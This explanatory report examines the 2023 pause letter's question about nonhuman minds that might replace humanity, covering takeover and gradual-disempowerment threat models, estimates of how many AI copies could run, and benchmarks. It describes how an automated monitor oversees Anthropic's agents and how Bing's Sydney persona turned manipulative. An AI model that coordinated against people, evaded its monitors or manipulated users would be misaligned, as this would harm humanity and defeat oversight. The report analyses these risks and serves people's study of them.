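# The 2023 AI pause letter's warning that nonhuman minds might outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us

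## The letter, its four questions and its authors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit organisation that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers. GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI, is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. This enables it to answer questions, write software and pass professional examinations. Training is the stage in which developers build such a model, and it takes a great deal of computing power.

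The letter is about 600 words long. It drew attention for its demand and for its signatories, who included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. People still quote its question about whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The drafters did not explain how such minds would do this.

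### Date, demand and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people first saw it about a week later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had circulated it under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media too early, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (31 March 2023). The New York Times, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, gave the release date as Wednesday 29 March. But *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported more than 1,100 signers on the Tuesday night. The broken embargo probably explains the difference.

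The drafters wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the drafters wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which would be independently audited and strict enough to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The drafters also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for safety research.

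The letter called for a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute stressed in its FAQ that the pause would not affect products already on the market and would apply only to the very few developers able to train such large models. Critics complained that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of a model's power, and pausing runs above some threshold.

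No laboratory paused in response. A year later, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected a pause in the short run.

Counts of the letter's signatures vary by date and source. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave over 30,000. Within about a week, a former Google employee who had just signed wrote in The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was reporting some 50,000. The count was lower, at 27,565, in the PDF of the letter that FLI made on 5 May 2023. Aguirre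 wrote of more than 30,000 in March 2024, and the letter's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

The high early numbers most likely counted names that people had submitted, while the low ones counted names that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had checked. This is an inference, but the first days were disorderly. FLI admitted that some people's names had been added falsely and maliciously before it was ready to publish. A commenter under Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the signatures were unverified and noted that the form had since added an email check. FLI now says that for its open letters it verifies emails, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its own staff review signatures. The best figure to use is therefore 31,810, with its date, and 50,000 is best treated as a report of what FLI was claiming in the first week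 or so.

### Who wrote it, and who only signed

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. FLI named two of the experts but none of the organisations' heads. The two were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the Mila institute in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

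Two press descriptions make the letter's authorship slightly less clear. Semafor's headline on Albergotti's interview calls Tegmark the letter's author, but in the article Albergotti writes only that he helped lead the effort. That fits FLI's own account, since Tegmark is its president. Other reports tied the letter to Musk, its most famous signatory. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described FLI as a non-profit that Musk funds and advises, and Reuters corrected its story to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, not the primary one. The foundation's donations are a reason to ask about Musk's influence, but they are not evidence that he wrote any of the text, and on FLI's account he did not.

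A signatory's views are weak evidence of what the drafters meant by the four questions, because signing a letter requires only agreement with its general drift. When journalists asked about signatories who had hedged, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. It also put a disclaimer at the top of the FAQ saying that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Bengio and Russell are intermediate cases, since they both advised on the text and signed it. Tegmark and other FLI staff also signed.

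### The four questions in their place

In the first paragraph, the drafters write that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and that laboratories are racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control. In the second, they write that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Human-competitive means roughly as good as a person who does the same job. The drafters cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on early experiments with the model. Artificial general intelligence is the usual name for AI that can match people at almost any task.

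The same sentence continues with "we must ask ourselves", which introduces four questions. The first is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The language models of 2023 could already do this. The second, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?", takes a worry of the time to its extreme, since no system then could have taken all the jobs. The third is "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The last is the shortest and broadest: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

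So the four questions start with a harm already in the news and end with the fate of civilisation. The first two, on propaganda and automation, describe things people would do or allow, and are worded without "might". The third is about nonhuman minds that "might eventually" replace us, which makes the outcome uncertain and leaves its timing open. The last is about whether to "risk" loss of control, so a reader can answer "no" without believing that loss of control is likely.

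The four questions may not belong together. Tristan Williams, another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, thought the propaganda question important but a departure from existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Two explanations from FLI cover propaganda and jobs but not minds that replace people, although Tegmark did talk about machines outsmarting humans and taking control when Albergotti interviewed him. Akhil, explaining to subscribers why FLI wanted a pause, listed bias, misinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to labour markets and the environment. A year later, Aguirre listed misinformation, mass automation, terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, and the concentration of power in a few hands, "and many more".

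Directly after the four questions, the drafters write, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This sentence treats the questions as decisions that somebody has to make. The drafters rule out tech leaders but don't name who should decide, though their later calls for regulators and government action suggest public authorities.

The other sentence sets a rule that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The drafters add that this confidence must be well founded and grow with the size of a system's possible effects. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developers. A reader who gives the replacement of humanity a one-in-fifty chance expects things to go well, but under the drafters' rule should still want to wait, because an effect of that size calls for far more than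 98 percent confidence.

The drafters then quote a statement in which OpenAI said that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might become important "at some point". They reply that the point is now, and they begin the next paragraph with "Therefore" and their demand for a pause.

The four questions connect the claim that AI is becoming human-competitive to the demand to stop training it. Many people would welcome a machine that can do general tasks as well as a person, so the letter has to give reasons for alarm, and the questions supply them. The "Therefore" rests on the rule about confidence, which applies as long as the bad outcomes are possible and nobody can yet rule them out. The drafters don't have to show that any of the four will happen, or how.

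The letter's text was changed early on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that his company was already training GPT-5, Gizmodo reported. But the four questions have stayed the same since the letter became widely known. The copies that Daily Nous and Stein-Perlman posted in the last days of March contain them word for word as on FLI's page today.

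### What a rhetorical question claims

A speaker asks a rhetorical question to suggest an answer rather than to learn one. A rhetorical question that begins "Should we ...?" nearly always suggests "no". The letter's wording encourages that answer, since few people would say yes to a flood of "untruth" or to the loss of even "the fulfilling" jobs.

The implied "no" is a judgement about what people ought to do, not a prediction. If a town councillor asks, "Should we build homes on land that might one day flood?", the councillor plainly thinks the town should not build. The question commits the councillor to the view that a flood is possible, but not to any view of when it will come, how likely it is, or what will cause it. Thirty dry years would therefore not mean that the councillor had made a wrong forecast.

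When they ask about nonhuman minds, the drafters also assume that people could develop such minds, and that the minds might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us. They imply that people should not develop them, at least under the conditions of 2023. They do not say that anyone will, and they give no date or probability for the result.

The drafters seem to treat the questions as both rhetorical and real. "We must ask ourselves" invites deliberation, and if the answer to all four were obvious, there would be no decision to keep from tech leaders. Both readings fit if the drafters thought that any fair public discussion would end in "no". They may have been right about most of the public, but a rhetorical question persuades only people who already share the answer, and not everyone does on replacement. Geoffrey Miller, who signed the letter, wrote under Stein-Perlman's post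 that many supporters of AI in the San Francisco Bay Area look forward to machines replacing humanity.

### Three ways to read the warning

The words "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" describe results, but the question doesn't include the chain of events by which AI would bring about the catastrophe. FLI didn't add one in its FAQ. Writers on AI risk have described several, and three fit the drafters' words closely enough to serve as readings of the question.

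In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize decisive power despite human resistance. In gradual obsolescence, people stop being needed for work, government and culture, and lose their influence. In competitive displacement, the firms, states or people who hand decisions to AI outcompete those who do not, until humans make few decisions.

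## What it means for nonhuman minds to outnumber and outsmart us

The pause letter's question "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" has to cover sudden takeover, gradual obsolescence and competitive displacement, and several of its words are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### The sentence word by word

The word "we" changes meaning within the letter. In "we call on all AI labs" it means the people who signed. In the four questions it seems to mean society at large, and the "us" at the end of the question about nonhuman minds can only mean humanity. A few companies are developing these minds, though a quick reading of the question suggests that the same people would develop them and be replaced by them. This is why the letter goes on to object to unelected tech leaders making such decisions.

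The letter describes laboratories racing to "develop and deploy" digital minds, but a paragraph later it asks only whether we should "develop" nonhuman minds. The narrower word fits the letter's demand to pause training. It fits "outnumber" less well, because the number of minds grows when companies run more copies of a model they already have. A laboratory could have observed the pause and still run as many copies of GPT-4 as its machines could hold.

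The letter says nonhuman minds "might eventually" outnumber and outsmart us, which sets no deadline, so the passage of time cannot refute it. Tegmark was bolder when he spoke in 2023 to The Lever, an American investigative news outlet. He complained that journalists dismissed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a long-term matter when it might be about two years away. More than three years have passed without it, so the letter's "eventually" has held up better than his estimate.

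The letter asks whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." "Obsolete" is rare as a verb and means to make something out of date. None of the four verbs entails the next, although their order suggests a sequence in which the minds multiply, become cleverer than we are, leave us with nothing useful to do and finally take our place. Bacteria outnumber us, with trillions in a single human body, but have neither outsmarted nor replaced us. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still play chess, watch it and pay to learn it. Engines made the working horse obsolete, but there are still horses. Replacing something doesn't require outsmarting it either, since knotweed can replace the native plants on a riverbank without having a mind.

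In an interview with The Lever, Tegmark also describes a possible order of events that differs from the letter's, with machines first matching people, then outnumbering them and finally outsmarting them. Once machines could do every job as well as people, including developing AI, a company such as Google could replace its thousands of AI developers with machines and make millions or billions of these "virtual employees". Their research would then produce something far beyond human intelligence.

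The letter's four verbs are best read as a list of increasingly serious outcomes. The "and" before "replace" joins them into a single outcome that is less likely than any one of them. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that artificial minds will outnumber us, a 70 percent chance that, if so, they will outsmart us, a 50 percent chance that this will make us obsolete, and a 30 percent chance that they will then replace us. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 8 percent. This reader thinks the first steps are probable and the last is improbable, but can still agree that all four might happen.

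Each step also needs an extra premise. Smarter machines make people obsolete only if they are cheap enough and if employers, governments and customers prefer them. Obsolete people lose their place only if they have no other protection, such as property, votes or force. The three readings differ mainly in the premises they add.

### What "minds" adds to "systems"

The pause letter uses the term "AI systems" when it calls for pausing their training, auditing them and tracking them. The word "minds" appears only twice, in "digital minds" in the opening paragraph and in the question about "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber us. Using "systems" there would have made the question less alarming. Nobody worries that thermostats outnumber people, because "outnumber" sounds like a threat only when the things counted are the same kind of thing as us.

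Calling machines "minds" could mean that they would be conscious, so that there would be something it is like to be one, or only that they would be competent, able to do what people do by thinking. The letter does not define "mind". Tegmark came closest to a definition when he told The Lever that artificial intelligence is "non-biological intelligence" and that intelligence is "the ability to accomplish goals". By this definition, which does not involve feelings, a chess program is intelligent at chess. AI researchers have always sought a machine that can accomplish all goals at least as well as humans. Tegmark's interviewer, David Sirota, asked whether a superintelligent machine would be alive or have feelings, but he called these philosophical questions and moved on to safety standards before Tegmark could reply.

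The word "minds" in the letter more likely refers to competence than to consciousness. Tegmark was only one of the people who drafted or advised on the letter, but its complaint that nobody can understand or control "digital minds" also concerns behaviour. Machines without consciousness could outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us just as well as conscious ones, though consciousness may matter a great deal to whether the replacement would be bad.

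The competence reading has a difficulty, though, because Tegmark's definition requires a goal but doesn't specify whose. A chess program wants nothing from its opponent, and people chose winning as its goal. For "minds" to replace us, either they must pursue something that conflicts with what we want, or some people must use them against the interests of others. The word "minds" suggests the first, because we usually credit a mind with purposes of its own, but the definition allows either.

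People argued about such words long before 2023. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed the phrase "mechanical brains" in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951. He said most scientists probably considered the phrase a newspaper stunt, but he thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains.

### Butler in 1863 and Turing in 1951

The worry is older than computers. On 13 June 1863, according to History of Information, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who signed himself Cellarius. Butler applied the idea of evolution to machines, beginning with the lever, the wedge and the pulley. He wrote that machines had improved far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. He asked what sort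 of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected the machines that succeed us to be competent and unfeeling. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, highlights his view that machines would gain from having no feelings or emotion. The letter says that nonhuman minds "might" replace us, but Butler thought the supremacy of the machines was only a question of time. He ended by calling, perhaps not wholly in earnest, for people to destroy every machine at once, a far larger demand than the letter's six-month pause on one kind of training run.

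Turing (1951) applied the worry to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He disputed the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler returned to his theme.

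Turing's argument that machines that outsmart us would take control doesn't depend on their numbers or on unemployment. He even thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were telling them. He expected machines to take control because they would learn quickly, last indefinitely and share what they learned. These are better reasons than the number of machines, as the arithmetic of copies shows.

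Tegmark told The Lever that Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good had given the same warning before him, and that it was close to a hundred years old. In 2023 it was seventy-two years old if dated from Turing's lecture, or a hundred and sixty if dated from Butler's letter.

### How many copies could run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so its owner can run many copies at once. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, and the machines used for training can run copies afterward. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

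Suppose that a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run and takes 90 days over it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the machines work at roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Suppose also that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to think at about the pace of a person. Then:

copies = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 640,000

That is about the population of Luxembourg. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, for which nobody has a firm figure. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the same machines run only 64,000 copies. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the chips are as busy running copies as they are during training. Finally, it assumes that each copy does the work of one person, which is an assumption about competence rather than computing power.

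Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did a similar calculation for the whole of humanity in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that even AIs no cleverer than people could "out-number and out-resource" us. The letter's wording is close to this, although the post is not among the works on AI risk that the drafters cite. Karnofsky also assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, but he supposed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2036, some 2,000 times larger than the one above. The same amount of computing would run several hundred million copies for a year each, which he put at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

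So even Karnofsky's first batch does not outnumber us. He argues that it would grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. They might reach billions. This growth is the least certain part of the argument, because it depends on there being enough chips and power stations to buy, and on each improvement making the next one possible quickly enough.

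Estimates for real companies vary even more. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gave a figure of about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and divided this by the number a person gets through in a working day. If a person thinks 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is around 240,000 tokens, which gives OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on programming tasks GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. The 7 million is a compromise between the two methods. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain, as others have done, gives only about 100,000.

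Epoch AI stressed that these 7 million AI workers can do only tasks that the model can already do, so they could not take over 7 million jobs. They are also few compared with a human workforce in the billions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If all of it were used as heavily as Epoch AI assumed OpenAI's was, and each copy of a model needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, it could run about 48 million copies, less than 1 percent of the world's population.

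Forecasters have expected the number of AI copies that can run at once to rise steeply with each new model. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with several such predictions. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told FLI in an interview that 3 million copies of GPT-5 could run in parallel, and ten times as many of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after artificial general intelligence arrives.

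The best recent figure for agents actually at work is much smaller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a copy of a model that takes actions, such as editing and running software, instead of only answering questions.

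If all 30,000 ran on one model, they could be counted as one mind doing 30,000 things or as 30,000 minds with identical training. "Outnumber" requires the second way of counting, and the letter gives no reason for choosing it.

AI agents can become hard to supervise long before their number rivals the population of a country. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor checked each one before the agent carried it out, blocking about one in 47,000. A second system, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. In this sense Anthropic's staff already have more agents than they can watch, and they rely on other machines for most of the monitoring.

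### Why speed and coordination matter more than headcount

The computing power that runs the 640,000 copies at human speed could instead run 12,800 copies that each think 50 times as fast. The total amount of thinking per day would be the same, but a faster copy could finish in about a week a chain of reasoning that would take a person a year. The larger group could not match this when each step depends on the one before, because adding more people does not shorten such a chain.

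The factor of 50 comes from the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with only 6 percent of its computing power. The projection depends on large gains in efficiency that had not happened when it was made. Fast thinking also helps less when work depends on slow physical processes, such as growing cells for an experiment.

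A large population of AIs would be a rival to humanity only if its members shared a purpose. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that the AIs, for whatever reason, work together against humanity, and he says little about how they would coordinate beyond noting that they could email each other. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed the letter on its first day, left open whether they would cooperate, asking Murray (2023) what happens when there is "a population of them with the ability to cooperate or compete". If the machines compete with one another, being outnumbered by them may be no worse than being outnumbered by other people.

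Some evidence of useful cooperation exists on a small scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

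The agents worked 800 hours between them and the two people perhaps 80, so the people did better per hour. The agents' advantage was that nine of them could work those 800 hours in under four days, without sleeping, and build on each other's results. The demonstration had no second group of agents working without the forum, so it does not show how much of the gain came from sharing. It is also a company's account of its own product. Still, the result took only nine agents, not a billion.

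### Where the machines stand on "outsmart"

Outsmarting people means getting the better of them, which requires an opponent. Chess has one, and computers already beat the best human players. Most tests of AI models have no opponent, only a task with a right answer or a program that has to work. These tests show how competent the models are, but readers have to infer how the models would fare against people trying to stop them.

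The most quoted measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. According to Understanding AI, METR timed hired programmers on a set of software tasks, then looked for the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, released in 2019, managed tasks that take a person about two seconds. GPT-5 managed tasks of about three hours in 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave METR's figure for the company's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. METR could not be more exact because its tasks were too easy to show the model's limit.

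The hours are the time a human programmer would need, not the time the model takes, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks are all software, so the hours don't measure whether a model can run a department, win a negotiation or notice that it has been given the wrong problem.

A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two before. But the index is limited to existing tests, and models keep scoring too high for those tests to measure further progress. Success on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research results from the original code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

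Anthropic has tried to measure real work instead. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, Mint reported. On a scale devised by Epoch AI, a model "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top of the scale, a model would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and release the solution without anyone's help. Claude did not reach that level in any of the work measured. The figures come from the company's own records and don't measure the quality of the work.

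By late 2026 the best models match or beat skilled people at a growing number of well-defined tasks, though people still choose most of the problems. This falls short of outsmarting humanity in the letter's sense, which would mean prevailing over all of us together, with our laboratories, courts and armies. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. By that definition, the real test is whether machines can accomplish their goals when those conflict with ours, and benchmarks don't test that.

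Sameer Singh, a colleague of Baldi's who did not sign the letter, thought in 2023 that its drafters had focused on the wrong danger. He told Murray that the models are "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to put into important uses but less reliable than they seem. The models have improved greatly since then, but one that fails half of its longest tasks still fits his description. Such a model can also take over much of someone's job without being smarter than that person.

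## Gradual obsolescence, in which people are no longer needed

The gradual reading of the pause letter starts from the possibility that machines will take people's jobs and there will be no other work to make up for the loss. Tegmark described it on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, a few weeks after the letter came out. He said that groups nobody needs fare badly, and gave the example of horses, which were replaced by cars. Strikes used to work because companies needed their workers, and a company that can run without its staff has little reason to settle.

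Tegmark's account was only partly gradual: life keeps getting better for a while, and then everybody loses at once. He gave The Lever a similar account, describing technology companies as hybrids of people and machines, driven by commercial pressure, with "less and less need for humans" as machines take over one role after another. By the time such a hybrid needed nobody, it would be too late to act. But he also told The Lever that the "asteroid" he was warning about was superintelligence, not job loss. He seems to see obsolescence as the stage in which people lose the means to resist, before something quicker finishes the process.

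Other writers have since worked out a version that needs no sudden ending.

### What happened to the horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, though horses could pull as well as before. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the American economics blogger Noah Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but horses also took up city land for stables and a great deal of human time, both of which people could use more profitably once motor vehicles arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the remaining horses are mostly for leisure and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

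The horse analogy shows that a useful creature can lose its role without anyone wishing it harm, but it is weaker as a forecast for people. Horses could not vote, save money or take anyone to court, and their owners decided how many to breed. Tegmark's other example, the strike, is closer to the human case because strikers have rights but still depend on somebody needing their work.

### How people could lose the economy, culture and the state

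*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published nearly two years after the letter, gives the most thorough version of the argument. It begins with the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work and thought.

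If AI does more of the work, both causes weaken. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever a system already rewards, even when that harms people. Damage in one system then spreads to the others, until people can no longer command resources or influence events. All of this could happen without an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national income, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how the two connect. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it to earn money, and the customer can afford it because someone pays for the customer's work. If machines do the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses lose much of their reason to care what ordinary people want.

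Companies have reasons to replace workers with AI besides pressure from rivals that have already done so. They can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. They pay no minimum wage or social insurance for a machine. Students and employers also speed up the replacement by no longer investing in skills they think AI will soon have.

People may first notice the change in a milder form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, and their members rely on the AI's judgement instead of their own, important work could drift away from human values even while people still do it.

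Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

In the cultural part of the argument, ideas and customs spread from person to person. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so a harmful idea might spread even without healthy human followers.

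Culture is the part of the argument with the least evidence, though Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The example only partly supports the argument, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating.

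The argument about the state is stronger, because some states already need their citizens less than others do. Governments have usually depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so. It could replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that don't. Elections might continue, but ministers would increasingly rely on AI in deciding which laws to pass and how to write them.

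Political scientists call countries that live on income such as oil revenue "rentier states". *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, also compares an AI-funded government to a rentier state. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable but cannot vote their rulers out. Their situation therefore looks more like relative disempowerment than destitution. Norway, by contrast, grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. *Position* draws a similar lesson and argues that governments should pass its tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

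Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them. A healthy system might rescue a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now rely on the state for money instead of funding it through their taxes. They depend on its goodwill when it has fewer reasons to show any. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, since keeping people alive takes resources that AI might use more productively. This step is less secure than the earlier ones because it requires absolute disempowerment, and their argument mostly supports relative disempowerment.

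### Would comparative advantage keep people in work?

Economists have long answered the fear that machines will take all the work by pointing out that everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than a machine at every task. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up the least of other things.

Suppose that an AI can make 10 reports or 4 repairs in an hour, and a person can make 1 of either. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one repair it could write 2.5 reports, while the person could write only 1. If reports sell for 10 dollars and AI hours are scarce, nobody will switch the AI to repairs for less than 25 dollars each. As long as enough customers want repairs at that price, the person can earn up to 25 dollars an hour from repairs, compared with 10 dollars from reports.

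Now suppose that anyone can buy as many AI hours as they like for 8 dollars each. The AI still makes 4 repairs an hour, so:

cost of one AI repair = 8 dollars ÷ 4 = 2 dollars

When a machine does a repair for 2 dollars, no customer will pay a person more for it. The person makes one repair an hour, so they can earn at most 2 dollars an hour. A report now costs 80 cents, so the person still earns more from repairs than from reports. They keep a comparative advantage in repairs, but can no longer live on the earnings.

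Smith defends the hopeful half of this example. He imagines that some amount of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor provides an appointment worth only $200, but it makes sense to hire her because the computing power is worth more when used for engineering. Smith does not think that cheaper AI would change this, because as AI makes society richer, people want more from it and the value of its best use keeps rising.

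Smith's claim is narrower than his title suggests, as he pointed out when he reposted the article on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. People are safe only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting them. Computing power might be such a limit, since chip factories keep getting more expensive to build, but energy is not, because people need it too. Smith accepts that if making more AI took only more energy, the market could starve people to power machines. He expects governments to prevent this and now favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can take.

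Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that wages will probably fall too low to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage tells people which work to do and says nothing about whether it will feed them. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, in which L is labour, K is capital such as factories and machines, and A is the level of technology:

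output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. AI that can do any job counts as additional labour. If labour and capital were the only scarce inputs, a and b would add up to 1, and doubling both inputs would leave wages unchanged. But land is also scarce and nobody can make much more of it, so a and b add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, for example, each doubling of labour and capital cuts wages by about 7 percent, and ten doublings cut them roughly in half.

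Better technology raises A and can outweigh this effect. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after the arrival of AI that can do all work, but he does not think innovation can continue forever. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay too low to live on, because some workers would starve and the rest would become more valuable. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so this limit would not protect people. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

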